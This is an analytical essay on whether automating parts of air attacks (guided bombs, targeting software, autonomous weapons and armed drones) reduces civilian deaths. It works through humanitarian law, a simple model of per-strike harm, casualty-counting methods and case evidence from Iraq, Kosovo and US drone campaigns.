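# Does delegating lethal decisions to machines improve compliance with humanitarian norms?

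## The claim, the law and how civilian harm is measured

Military automation means giving machines work in an attack that soldiers once did, such as steering a bomb, searching for targets or firing. Some of it predates computers. In 1907, governments agreed rules for naval mines that explode on contact. Guided bombs, drones and image-recognition software have since taken over more of the work. International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight, covers the use of all these machines. Supporters of automation believe that machines help armed forces obey that law and kill fewer civilians. Critics fear the speed that comes with them. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian deaths in air strikes, warns that the rush to make more decisions faster risks deadly mistakes.

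In its strong form, the claim is that a force with good machines should kill fewer civilians than the same force without them, for the same military result. It appears in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for UN talks in Geneva. Accurate bombs can carry smaller warheads, and a pilot needs fewer of them. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Software can search hours of drone video and show a commander civilians who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Soldiers who send a robot ahead of a patrol can wait before shooting back.

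A year later, the United States went further in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). It argued that the law might call for using a weapon that picks its own targets if that weapon would discriminate better than a minefield or an artillery barrage.

Most of the evidence in the two papers is about what the weapons can do. The bridge is a good example of how guided bombs reduce the number of bombs and sorties needed, but neither paper compares civilian deaths with and without the technology.

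### Aiming, finding targets and deciding to fire

The claim covers three different jobs, and success at one of them is poor evidence of success at another.

In aiming, a person picks the target and the machine guides the weapon to it. A guided munition steers itself to a point that someone chose beforehand or marks with a laser. In one of the United States examples, an operator spots an enemy anti-aircraft missile battery and fires a missile at it. The missile's sensors pick up the battery's radar emissions, an onboard computer matches them against a stored library, and the missile homes in on the battery.

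An article in The Conversation, by a researcher who has watched British drone crews, distinguishes accuracy (how near a weapon lands to its aim point) from precision (how large and predictable the blast is). A 2,000-pound bomb with a satellite-guidance kit lands within 10 to 30 metres of its target but can kill people several hundred metres away. The kit steers to coordinates and cannot detect civilians. The guided bombing of Iraq and Kosovo between 1991 and 2003 is mainly a test of aiming. The same is true of the American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan and the air war against Islamic State, although in those campaigns long aerial surveillance also influenced which targets people chose.

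Finding targets comes earlier in an attack. Software sifts sensor data and suggests what to hit, and a person approves or rejects the suggestion. Such a targeting support system can be as simple as a radar that traces incoming shells back to the gun, but it can also be very broad. In the fictional attack that Airwars uses to explain the technology, algorithms scan satellite pictures and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, one of them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. If the trucks are delivering food, a perfectly aimed bomb will still hit the wrong target. American strikes in Somalia from 2017 to 2019, the target lists for Gaza and the 2026 air campaign against Iran all bear on target finding.

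Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a vehicle's active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets. An anti-tank mine is a cruder one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost always under the supervision of a person who can step in. Older evidence on delegating the decision to fire comes from automatic air defence, as on the American cruiser Vincennes in 1988 and in Iraq in 2003, though people still shared in the decisions. Newer evidence comes from attack drones in Ukraine, some piloted and some not.

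The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes guidance that locks on to a target a person has chosen, and software that only advises. This distinction is sensible because the record of guided bombs doesn't show whether a weapon would choose its own targets well.

### What the law requires

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is therefore a lawful target during the trip, but becomes a civilian object again once it is back with its owner. People can change status within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much the same to a sensor.

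The proportionality rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a commander wants to destroy one parked ammunition truck and expects the strike to kill thirty civilians in the apartment block beside it. The truck is a lawful target, but the attack is very probably unlawful. Bombing the same truck on an empty road would raise no such problem.

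Precautions are all the feasible steps to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. If the ammunition truck is due to leave town in an hour and waiting has no disadvantage, the commander should wait. The duty also covers the choice of weapon, warnings where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack if the facts turn out to be different.

The American government and the ICRC agree that these duties fall on people, not machines. They disagree about how much a person can judge in advance. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that this person must ensure every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It thinks this is hardly achievable when the targets are people, and it wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The American government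 holds that existing law is enough and that a commander can weigh the general risk to civilians beforehand, as commanders already do with anti-tank mines.

The difference is clearest in the rule on precautions. The ICRC compares an autonomous weapon with one that a person can still stop, and finds that the law may require the one a person can stop. The United States compares autonomous weapons with mines and artillery, in which case the law may favour the autonomous weapon. Both are proper applications of the same rule, and which one fits depends on what else the commander had available.

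A low civilian death toll is weak evidence that a force obeyed the law of war, and a high one does not establish a violation. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known and expected beforehand, whereas a death toll records what happened. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians after mistaking a family's car for a militant's, and the US Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law of war, according to The Conversation. A unit that fires rockets blindly toward a town, however, breaks the law even if every rocket lands in an empty field, and troops who shoot surrendering soldiers commit a war crime without killing any civilians.

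### Harm per strike and total harm

Civilians die in air strikes in two main ways. In a misidentification, the attacker strikes people or objects in the wrong belief that they are a lawful target. In collateral harm, the attacker has identified the target correctly and civilians nearby die. A simple formula for total civilian deaths, H, keeps the two apart:

H = N × [m × a + (1 − m) × b]

N is the number of strikes, m the share of them that hit a misidentified target, a the average number of civilians who die in a misidentified strike, and b the average number who die in a correct one. The part in square brackets is harm per strike. Better aim lowers b. It leaves m alone, because a guidance system has no bearing on whether the person who chose the target was right. (A smaller warhead may lower a somewhat as well.)

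The numbers below are invented, to show how the terms work against each other.

| Situation | N | m | a | b | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 77.5 |
| Better aim | 100 | 5% | 6 | 0.1 | 0.395 | 39.5 |
| Better aim, twice the strikes | 200 | 5% | 6 | 0.1 | 0.395 | 79 |
| Better aim, hurried checking | 100 | 11.5% | 6 | 0.1 | 0.779 | 77.9 |
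| Old aim, better identification | 100 | 2.5% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.638 | 63.8 |

At the start, misidentified strikes kill 30 civilians (100 × 0.05 × 6) and correct ones kill 47.5 (100 × 0.95 × 0.5). Better aim cuts deaths from correct strikes to 9.5, so civilian deaths per strike fall by 49%. An air force could truthfully advertise that improvement, but if it then carries out 200 strikes instead of 100, 79 civilians die, slightly more than the original 77.5.

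Let h₀ and N₀ be the harm per strike and the number of strikes before the change, and h₁ and N₁ the same quantities after it. Total harm falls only if N₁ × h₁ is smaller than N₀ × h₀, or equivalently if N₁ ÷ N₀ is smaller than h₀ ÷ h₁. If harm per strike falls by a fraction r, the number of strikes can grow by a factor of up to 1 ÷ (1 − r) before total harm exceeds its earlier level. A cut of one half allows twice as many strikes, and a cut of 80% allows five times as many. In the example, the limit is 0.775 ÷ 0.395, or about 1.96, so total harm exceeds its earlier level at the 197th strike.

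Better aim can also reduce civilian deaths per strike only so far. If b fell to zero, misidentification would still kill an average of 0.3 civilians per strike, and total harm would pass its old level at 259 strikes. Misidentification accounts for 39% of deaths at the starting point and 76% once aim has improved, so who chooses the target and how matters more as weapons become more accurate.

Software that does the second job, finding targets, could raise or lower m, the share of mistakes. In the last row of the table, a system halves m while the bombs stay the same, and deaths fall by about 18%. In the row above it, the bombs are better but checking is more hurried, so m rises from 5% to 11.5%. That cancels the whole benefit of better aim, even though the number of strikes stays the same.

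In a real war, a change in one term can also change the others. Software that proposes targets faster makes it possible to raise N, and people who have to approve more targets have less time for each, which may raise m. Confidence in a small warhead may lead a commander to accept a target on a crowded street that they would have rejected with a larger one, which raises b again. A government's rules of engagement, the orders that set out when its forces may fire, determine how many civilian deaths it will tolerate in a strike. The Conversation argues that armed forces want precise weapons chiefly because they are more lethal. The gains may still be real, but harm per strike and the number of strikes have to be considered together.

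### Who counts the dead

Armed forces have information that outsiders lack, such as which aircraft dropped which bomb and what the crew could see. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) explains how the Pentagon uses this information. Officials count a casualty when they judge it "more likely than not" that an American operation killed or injured a civilian. They exclude anyone who forfeited civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. They found that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 had harmed civilians. The units involved visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested. Another 15 incidents there were still awaiting assessment in February 2026.

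Corrections can take years. In 2025, US Africa Command added a teenage boy to the toll of an April 2018 strike in Somalia after civil society groups supplied new information. There are also simple errors. For a strike near Saada in Yemen, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but its text reverses the figures, so the Yemen total is either 153 or 132 dead.

The definition of a civilian can affect casualty counts more than mistakes do. The department found no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, where American forces struck boats. It describes its opponents there as "narco-terrorists". One official who spoke to The Intercept (2026) called the report a joke.

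Military records also probably miss misidentifications more often than collateral deaths, which affects m in particular. A crew that kills civilians in the belief that they are fighters will report dead fighters, and the mistake comes to light only if somebody later checks. When a crew causes collateral harm, it at least knows that other people were present.

The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) uses a different standard, set out in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019). Its staff need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a certain number of people died at a given place and date. They usually want two further independent sources to corroborate a piece of information, or one if the first source is a reliable witness. In wars they have generally counted only deaths that weapons caused directly, so a patient who dies because the hospital has closed is not counted. They may also presume,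 for instance, that people killed in the bombing of a market were civilians unless there is information to the contrary.

Strict rules for recording casualties make each entry more reliable but lower the total. In Syria, the UN counted only victims for whom it had a first name, a family name, a father's name, and a date and place of death. OHCHR warns that leaving out unidentified people can skew the data, for example when most of them are women and children. It adds that recording a casualty does not amount to finding a violation, although high numbers may point to one.

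Independent recorders draw on a wider range of sources. Airwars researchers check local-language news and social media every day and grade each incident, according to the group's *Methodology*. "Confirmed" means that a belligerent has accepted responsibility. "Fair" means that there are two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. "Weak" means that there is a single source, and "Contested" means that there are competing claims about who was responsible. An incident is "Discounted" when the dead turn out to have been combatants or when another party was most likely responsible. A count of only the confirmed cases will therefore largely reproduce what the belligerents have admitted.

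Published tolls often come as a range because reports conflict. Iraq Body Count, which has compiled deaths in Iraq since 2003, mainly from media reports, publishes exact rules for setting the range. The maximum and minimum for an incident are the highest and lowest civilian tolls that at least two independent sources give. People whose civilian status remains in dispute count only toward the maximum, as do deaths that another entry may already include. Suppose two newspapers report five dead in a strike, two others report eight, and it remains unclear whether two of the dead were militiamen. The range is then three to eight. If a morgue reports four bodies that may come from the same strike, the two entries together range from three to twelve.

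Other groups settle disputed status by following the majority of sources or by giving priority to certain kinds of source, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*. Such choices can change a finding. Common Dreams (2021) reported that in Airwars' tally of two decades of American air campaigns, 2003 was the deadliest year by the minimum count and 2017 by the maximum.

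Measuring harm per strike also requires a count of strikes, which depends on how a strike is defined. The American-led coalition against Islamic State defined a strike as one or more attacks in roughly the same place that produce a single effect. One bomb on one vehicle counted as a strike, as did dozens of bombs dropped by several aircraft on a compound. A thousand bombs could therefore count as a thousand strikes or as a hundred, and harm per strike would differ tenfold for the same deaths. Comparisons of harm per strike are meaningful only when strikes are counted the same way. Another article in The Conversation criticises Airwars and a similar group for keeping no running total of dead combatants, which is needed to calculate how many civilians died for each fighter.

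Undercounting does not distort a before-and-after comparison if the share of deaths recorded stays constant. If recorders catch 60% of deaths both before and after a new system arrives, the ratio h₀ ÷ h₁ is still correct. But if the share drops from 80% to 40%, harm per strike will seem to halve even if actual harm has not changed. This problem could affect recent American figures. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, departments had stopped funding the data platform for civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. For outside recorders, the error may run the other way, because a war that people film on their phones leaves more evidence than one in a place with no signal.

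### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect count of civilian harm would not show what the force would have done without the machine. It might have attacked the same target with a cruder bomb, shelled it, sent in infantry, or left it alone. The technology's estimated effect on civilian harm depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

In the third row of the table, better aim goes with 200 strikes and 79 deaths. If the force would otherwise have made its 100 old-style strikes and ignored the other 100 targets, the new bombs cause 1.5 more deaths. If it would have shelled those other targets and killed two civilians, the total without the new bombs would have been 79.5, so the new bombs cause 0.5 fewer deaths. Whether the new bombs reduce deaths therefore depends on a guess about whether shelling that never happened would have killed as few as two people. In practice,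 supporters tend to compare the machine with artillery, while critics compare it with no strike at all.

Before-and-after comparisons have a related problem, because a government may loosen its rules of engagement or order more strikes in the same months that it introduces the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm in American strikes on Somalia. This finding counts against the claim that the software saved lives, but it does not by itself show that the software caused additional deaths. To separate the software's effect from the policy's, an analyst needs to compare strikes with and without it, under the same rules, against similar targets, and with deaths counted the same way. Some armed forces do not keep even the basic records for this. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence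 for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting.

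## Guided bombs over Iraq and Kosovo, 1991 to 2003

Guided bombs are the simplest case of automation in air attack, because people choose the target and the machine only steers. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion. If better aim saves civilians, there should be evidence of it from the wars of those twelve years.

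### How guided bombs work

A laser-guided bomb flies toward a laser spot that someone in an aircraft or on the ground holds on the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the light reflected from that spot, and a small computer moves the fins to steer. The operator can keep the laser on a moving vehicle, or swing it onto empty ground if a civilian comes into view. But even light cloud can disrupt the beam, as Peter Lee notes in Asia Times.

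Satellite guidance works through cloud. The United States first used its version, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), in combat over Kosovo. The JDAM is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The crew load the coordinates of the aim point, and as the bomb falls, the kit works out its position from gyroscopes and GPS signals and steers to those coordinates, whether or not they are correct.

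Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. For the 2,000-pound JDAM the published figure in 2003 was 13 metres, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, part of a study of the Iraq invasion by the New York-based human rights group. The retired American pilot Phillip Meilinger, in *Sanctuary from Above*, gives five metres as the standard figure a decade later. The other half of the bombs land farther out. If the misses scatter evenly around the aim point and follow a bell curve, the share landing within a distance r is

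1 − 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)

About 94% of bombs land within 26 metres of the aim point, which is twice the CEP. The formula covers only bombs whose guidance works. In Basra in April 2003, a laser-guided bomb apparently landed on a road a few hundred metres from its target.

CEP also leaves out the blast. Carl Conetta, an analyst at the Project on Defense Alternatives, a small American think tank, reports in *‘Precision warfare’* (2017) that a 2,000-pound bomb destroys or kills almost everything within 35 metres, and a 500-pound bomb almost everything within 20. He argues that these weapons owe much of their success to blasts large enough to make up for a near miss.

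Accuracy greatly reduces the number of bombs needed to hit a target. CNA, a research organisation that studied the 1991 war, calculated that 60% of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges hit them, against fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. If each bomb's chance of hitting is independent of the others, a commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs three guided bombs or at least 32 unguided ones. About one of the three guided bombs would miss, compared with about 30 of the 32 unguided ones. In a town, having so many fewer misses could save many lives.

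Manufacturers and the Pentagon promised that each target would need only one guided bomb. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, checked this against the strike records. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) reported that aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target they destroyed. Cloud, smoke and even humidity degraded the sensors. Pilots said they sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck, or whether a target was already destroyed.

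Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that the audit made guided weapons look no better than older and cheaper ones. The tonnage figure is a poor measure of accuracy because damage reports arrived late, so crews went back to bomb targets that may already have been destroyed. By 2003 the ratio was about three munitions for every two aim points, although a large building can have several aim points.

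### Three campaigns compared

The table's Iraq figures come from Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) and the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary that the air commander's staff compiled as the invasion ended. The Kosovo figures come from Human Rights Watch.

| Campaign | Munitions dropped | Guided share | Civilian deaths | Deaths from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | about 227,000 (American aircraft only) | 6.5% by number, 8% by weight | more than 3,500 | air and ground war |
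| Kosovo, 1999 | – | about a third | 488 to 527 | NATO bombing |
| Iraq, 2003 | 29,199 | 65% to 68% | 3,200 to 4,300 | air and ground war |

The range for 2003 depends on whether 908 guided cluster bombs are included. The Air Force counts them as guided, but Human Rights Watch leaves them out of its count of precision weapons because a cluster bomb scatters small bomblets over a wide area however well it steers.

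The guided share of munitions rose between the 1991 and 2003 wars mainly because the number of unguided munitions fell from roughly 212,000 to 9,251. By Conetta's count, the number of guided munitions rose by about a third, from 14,825 to 19,948. Human Rights Watch, using GAO data, calculates that slightly more guided munitions were used in 1991 than in 2003.

The number of civilian deaths per munition is a misleading measure of how dangerous guided bombs are. It rose from about 16 per thousand munitions in 1991 to about 128 in 2003, but nearly three quarters of the munitions in 1991 went to targets connected with Iraq's ground forces, many of them in the desert, and tanks and artillery killed many of the civilians counted in 2003.

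Kosovo is a cleaner case because NATO fought only from the air. A Human Rights Watch team spent twenty days in Serbia and Montenegro in August 1999, and other researchers worked in Kosovo. They confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs killed civilians, while American officials acknowledged 20 to 30. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) points out that the Yugoslav foreign ministry claimed "several thousands" of deaths, although its own detailed account listed around 400. Human Rights Watch's count of about 500 civilian deaths is the best available, but the group accepts that it may be incomplete.

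Few of the known causes of unintended damage involve steering. The American deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, discussed 30 cases. In ten of them, the bomb hit its target but also killed civilians. In three, the pilot picked the wrong target. Hamre blamed a technical fault in only two. The Pentagon had not explained most of the others.

Many of the worst incidents began with a mistake about who was on the ground. On 14 April NATO pilots attacked a convoy near Djakovica that they thought was military, and 73 civilians died. In the village of Korisa, bombs killed as many as 87 people; Yugoslav forces may have been using displaced civilians there as shields. NATO used only guided weapons against Belgrade, yet the capital had as many fatal incidents as any other city. In the deadliest, the bombs hit the state television headquarters as intended, so better aim could not have saved the people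 inside. Human Rights Watch considers the headquarters an unlawful target.

Human Rights Watch's *New figures civilian deaths Kosovo war* (2000) attributes a third of the incidents and more than half of the deaths to attacks on "illegitimate or questionable targets". This category includes attacks on the television headquarters and several bridges, but also cluster bomb attacks, where the problem may be the weapon rather than the target. Cluster bombs killed between 90 and 150 people.

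NATO changed its rules during the Kosovo war. After attacks on 12 and 14 April, commanders told pilots not to strike military vehicles that were mixed in with civilian ones. After bombs killed civilians on a bridge at Varvarin at midday on 30 May, commanders ruled out attacks on bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days and on holidays. The White House stopped American use of cluster bombs in mid-May, days after they killed civilians in the city of Nis. None of these measures required a new weapon, and Human Rights Watch argues that NATO could have taken such steps earlier.

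The end of the campaign also offers a rough test of guidance. In late May NATO was running short of guided bombs, so their share fell while the bombing reached its peak. Human Rights Watch found that fatal incidents per strike stayed fairly constant throughout the war, and concluded that civilian deaths did not necessarily depend on the pace of bombing. But at a constant rate per strike, more strikes bring more fatal incidents, and incidents did peak in the last three days of May. The steady rate also does not show that guidance was useless, because most of the extra unguided bombs fell on largely empty parts of Kosovo.

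### Predicting civilian harm, and the strikes on Iraq's leaders

For the 2003 invasion, American planners used collateral damage estimates to try to predict civilian harm before each attack. They used a computer model to calculate which weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day would do the most damage to the target with the fewest civilian casualties. They could then choose a smaller bomb, delay the explosion until the bomb was underground, attack at night when the streets were empty, or decide not to attack the target.

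If a strike was expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve it personally. The threshold determined who made the decision but set no upper limit on deaths. One official at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that staff had briefed President Bush on a list of 24 to 28 high-casualty targets, and that American forces later hit 20.

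The system seems to have worked for targets that planners had studied months ahead. Human Rights Watch spent a month investigating in Iraq and found that most air strikes did little harm to civilians. This is evidence for the humanitarian claim, although guidance was only one part of the method. The bombs made it possible to hit a single building, and the estimate helped people decide which building to hit, when, and with which weapon.

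The method was much weaker against targets that came up at short notice. During the war the United States launched 50 air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of them. Human Rights Watch examined four of these strikes, which killed 42 civilians: 18 in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad, 17 in Basra, six in al-Karrada and one at al-Dura farm.

Intelligence, reportedly from an intercepted satellite phone call, suggested that Saddam Hussein was in a building in al-Mansur. A bomber dropped four 2,000-pound JDAMs about 45 minutes later. Military leaders praised the speed, but a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that there had been too little time for an adequate collateral damage estimate.

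The bombs had a CEP of 13 metres, but the phone's GPS chip gave its position only to within 100 metres. The caller could have been anywhere in a circle of 31,400 square metres. A 2,000-pound bomb with a lethal radius of 35 metres would have covered about 12% of that circle if it landed in the middle. Four bombs whose lethal areas did not overlap would have covered just under half. The phone's location also did not prove who was holding it.

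In Basra the target was Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali". A bomb destroyed the intended house and killed 17 people in the homes on either side. It was apparently a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, the smallest guided bomb available. Neighbours said they had never seen al-Majid in the area, and coalition forces captured him that August. So the attackers were wrong about the target, and the blast was too large for the street even if they had been right.

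A collateral damage estimate gives little protection against the first of these errors, because it predicts harm to people near a target on the assumption that the target is there. In the harm formula, it can lower b but not m, the share of mistaken strikes. Slow feedback made the problem worse. Reviews of earlier strikes should have shown well before the fiftieth attempt that the leadership attacks were failing, but one Central Command official described the review process as "broken".

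The gap between planned and hurried strikes continued after 2003. Meilinger, citing Human Rights Watch's research, reports that 35 of the 5,342 air strikes that dropped major munitions in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007 caused collateral damage. Only two of the 35 were planned, and most of the others were responses to calls for help from troops under fire.

### Similar death tolls in 1991 and 2003

Conetta's comparison of the two Iraq wars is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the expectation that accurate weapons reduce civilian deaths. In 2003 aircraft used 13% as many munitions as in 1991, and the share that were guided was about ten times as high. Yet civilian deaths were about the same. The figure for 1991 is 3,664, and the midpoint of Conetta's estimate for 2003 is 3,750. Conetta describes the later toll as higher, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. The civilian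 share of all Iraqi deaths rose from roughly one in seven to nearly one in three.

The two totals come from different methods. For 1991, Conetta relies on the demographer Beth Osborne Daponte, who began with 2,665 deaths from witness reports gathered by Human Rights Watch. Daponte compared these, province by province, with the Iraqi government's list of 2,278 deaths, and added the difference wherever the government's number was higher. The resulting total omits deaths that neither source recorded.

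For the 2003 war, Conetta started from journalists' surveys of hospital and burial records and tried to exclude fighters who had died in civilian clothes. For example, staff at al-Karama hospital in Baghdad listed 450 dead as "probably civilians", of whom 135 were women or children. Conetta assumed that civilian men ran twice the risk of women and children, because more of them were outdoors. That implies about 115 civilian men, so the other 200 men were probably fighters. If civilian men ran three times the risk, the number of fighters falls to about 140. The Project on Defense Alternatives calls its totals working estimates, and a difference of a few hundred deaths between the wars would mean little.

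Conetta attributes the result to the wars' different aims and the ground fighting they required, not to the bombs. In 1991 the coalition wanted Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and its main ground campaign lasted 100 hours. Overthrowing the government in 2003 meant fighting through the cities where it held power. Conetta measures each ground war by multiplying the number of brigades in combat by the days they fought, which gives under 150 for 1991 and over 400 for 2003.

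A fair test of guided bombs would therefore exclude deaths from ground fighting. Meilinger quotes Human Rights Watch's finding that ground combat caused "the vast majority of deaths" in 2003. If that means 70%, air strikes killed about 1,100 civilians. Air attacks presumably killed most of the civilians who died in 1991, so deaths from bombing may have fallen by well over half. But the 1991 toll is also uncertain. Meilinger cites estimates ranging from fewer than 1,000 to 5,000 civilian deaths from air attacks that year, and at the low end of that range there was no fall.

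Bombing probably became less deadly for civilians between the two wars, but the larger aims of the second war offset the gain. Removing the regime still killed thousands of civilians, however accurate the bombs were, and that is a serious objection to what leaders were promising. In April 2003 President Bush told workers at a Boeing plant that "we can target a regime, not a nation", according to the Project on Defense Alternatives' *Disappearing the Dead*.

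Conetta goes further in a later essay, arguing that accurate weapons make governments readier to go to war and that air forces use the extra safety to attack targets closer to civilians. The evidence for the first claim is thin. The United States has conducted air campaigns in a dozen countries since the Cold War, but this does not show that presidents would have stayed out with worse bombs. The second claim is more convincing. It is hard to imagine a commander in 2003 sending unguided 2,000-pound bombs into a Baghdad neighbourhood to kill one man, yet with guided bombs the attack on al-Mansur seemed reasonable enough to approve in under an hour.

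### The comparison with area bombing

Guided bombs look much better when compared with the bombing of earlier wars. At the start of the Second World War, Britain ordered its bombers to avoid civilian deaths as far as possible. Daylight raids lost too many aircraft to German fighters and guns, and at night the crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. By early 1942 the Royal Air Force was aiming at cities, partly for that reason and partly in retaliation for German raids. American bombers later attacked Japanese cities too. For Vietnam, Meilinger uses estimates that fighting on land and at sea killed more than 440,000 civilians and that air attack caused a quarter of all civilian deaths, which implies about 147,000 deaths from the air. NATO's 78 days of bombing in 1999 killed about 500 civilians.

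The history does show that inaccuracy can push an air force toward killing civilians. If crews cannot hit a factory, their commanders must either leave it alone or bomb the district around it. With guided bombs they can hit the factory itself, so they have much less excuse for flattening a neighbourhood. The bridge figures from 1991 also support this.

The totals cannot show how many lives guidance saved, because the wars differed greatly in length and scale, and in 1942 the city itself was the target. A modern air force could use guided bombs to destroy homes efficiently if its government wanted that. In *Chasing Success* (2016), a history written for the US Air Force's research institute, former Pentagon official Sarah Sewall argues that technology made lower civilian harm possible but that people had to choose it. She traces those choices largely to public scrutiny and to the limits that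 political leaders imposed after bombs had killed civilians.

The 1991 war supports Sewall's view. Judging by Conetta's figures, only about one in seven of the munitions that American aircraft used even away from the battlefield were guided. Yet an American journalist who visited Iraq was surprised to find no urban destruction like that of the Second World War. The coalition probably used guided bombs for much of its bombing in city centers, but it had also decided not to target the cities themselves.

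## American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan

The bomber crew that attacked al-Mansur in 2003 could hit a building but could not see who was inside. Armed drones were expected to help with that, because a Predator, or its larger successor the Reaper, can circle above a house for hours while a crew far away watches through its cameras. The crew can then guide a missile onto the target with a laser. People still choose the target and decide to fire, so in those respects a drone is no more automated than a guided bomb. But it gives the crew much more time to look and keeps them out of danger.

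The CIA began drone strikes against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Pakistan in 2004. In Yemen the CIA and the military both carried out strikes, and in Afghanistan drones supported an army already at war. The evidence from Pakistan and Yemen is mainly about whether strikes became safer over time. Only the evidence from Afghanistan directly compares drones with crewed aircraft.

### Counting civilians in a covert campaign

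*Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (Long War Journal, 2009) gives three very different estimates of how many civilians the strikes in Pakistan had killed by late 2009. New America, a Washington think tank, used press reports to count at least 500 militants and 250 civilians killed since 2006. The Long War Journal, a website that follows jihadist groups, counted 885 militants and 94 civilians. An American official put the civilian toll at about 20.

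Civilians made up a third of the dead in New America's count and less than a tenth in the Long War Journal's. Woods (2013) described a secret Pakistani government document in which officials in the tribal areas, where the strikes took place, listed at least 147 civilians among 746 dead from 2006 to 2009, or about a fifth.

Sources disagree mainly about who the dead were, and much less about the number of strikes. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) gives 353 strikes in Pakistan under President Barack Obama. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, had recorded 370 by the end of 2015, according to its *Monthly Updates on the Covert War* (2016).

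The Bureau of Investigative Journalism started tracking drone strikes because reports from Pakistan contradicted officials who denied that drones were killing civilians. It lists a strike once two credible sources report it, and it records civilian deaths if any report mentions them (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011). If it cannot name the dead, it calls the deaths "reported" and not confirmed. According to the notes to its spreadsheet, *US drone strikes in Pakistan*, the lowest figure from any source becomes the minimum and the highest becomes the maximum. For example, if one newspaper reported five dead militants and another reported three militants and two villagers, the Bureau would record zero to two civilian deaths, while a tracker that trusted only the first newspaper would record none.

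Whether the people killed in a strike are classed as civilians can depend on the source. In Yemen in August 2012, Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, went out to meet three fighters who had come to his village to confront him. Missiles hit the group and killed him. Unnamed Yemeni officials said that all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters, and his family spent years in American and German courts trying to establish that he was a civilian. Serle (2016), who reported the case for the Bureau, also describes a strike on a car in Pakistan that killed 16-year-old Tariq Khan and his cousin days after Tariq had attended an anti-drone rally. An American official insisted that the people in the car were militants.

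The Columbia Human Rights Clinic checked the casualty counts of the Bureau, New America and the Long War Journal against the media reports for 2011. It found that two of the three had significantly and consistently underestimated the number of civilians who might have died. That number is uncertain because a press report is often the only evidence, and armed groups had reasons to exaggerate civilian deaths and hide deaths among their own members.

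In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, published the government's figures in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It covers 473 strikes from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015, and estimates that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. It excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. According to the Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016), the figures include strikes by crewed aircraft and special forces raids as well as drone strikes.

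For the same period, the Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths. Dividing each estimate by the government's 473 strikes gives 0.14 to 0.25 civilian deaths per strike for the government's estimate and 0.8 to 1.7 for the Bureau's.

The US government's definition of a non-combatant excludes members of an enemy force, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone the United States may target in national self-defence. Analysts can use secret intelligence to decide who belongs to an armed group, such as evidence that someone gave or carried out orders within it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denies that officials treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and says the non-combatant total includes people of uncertain status.

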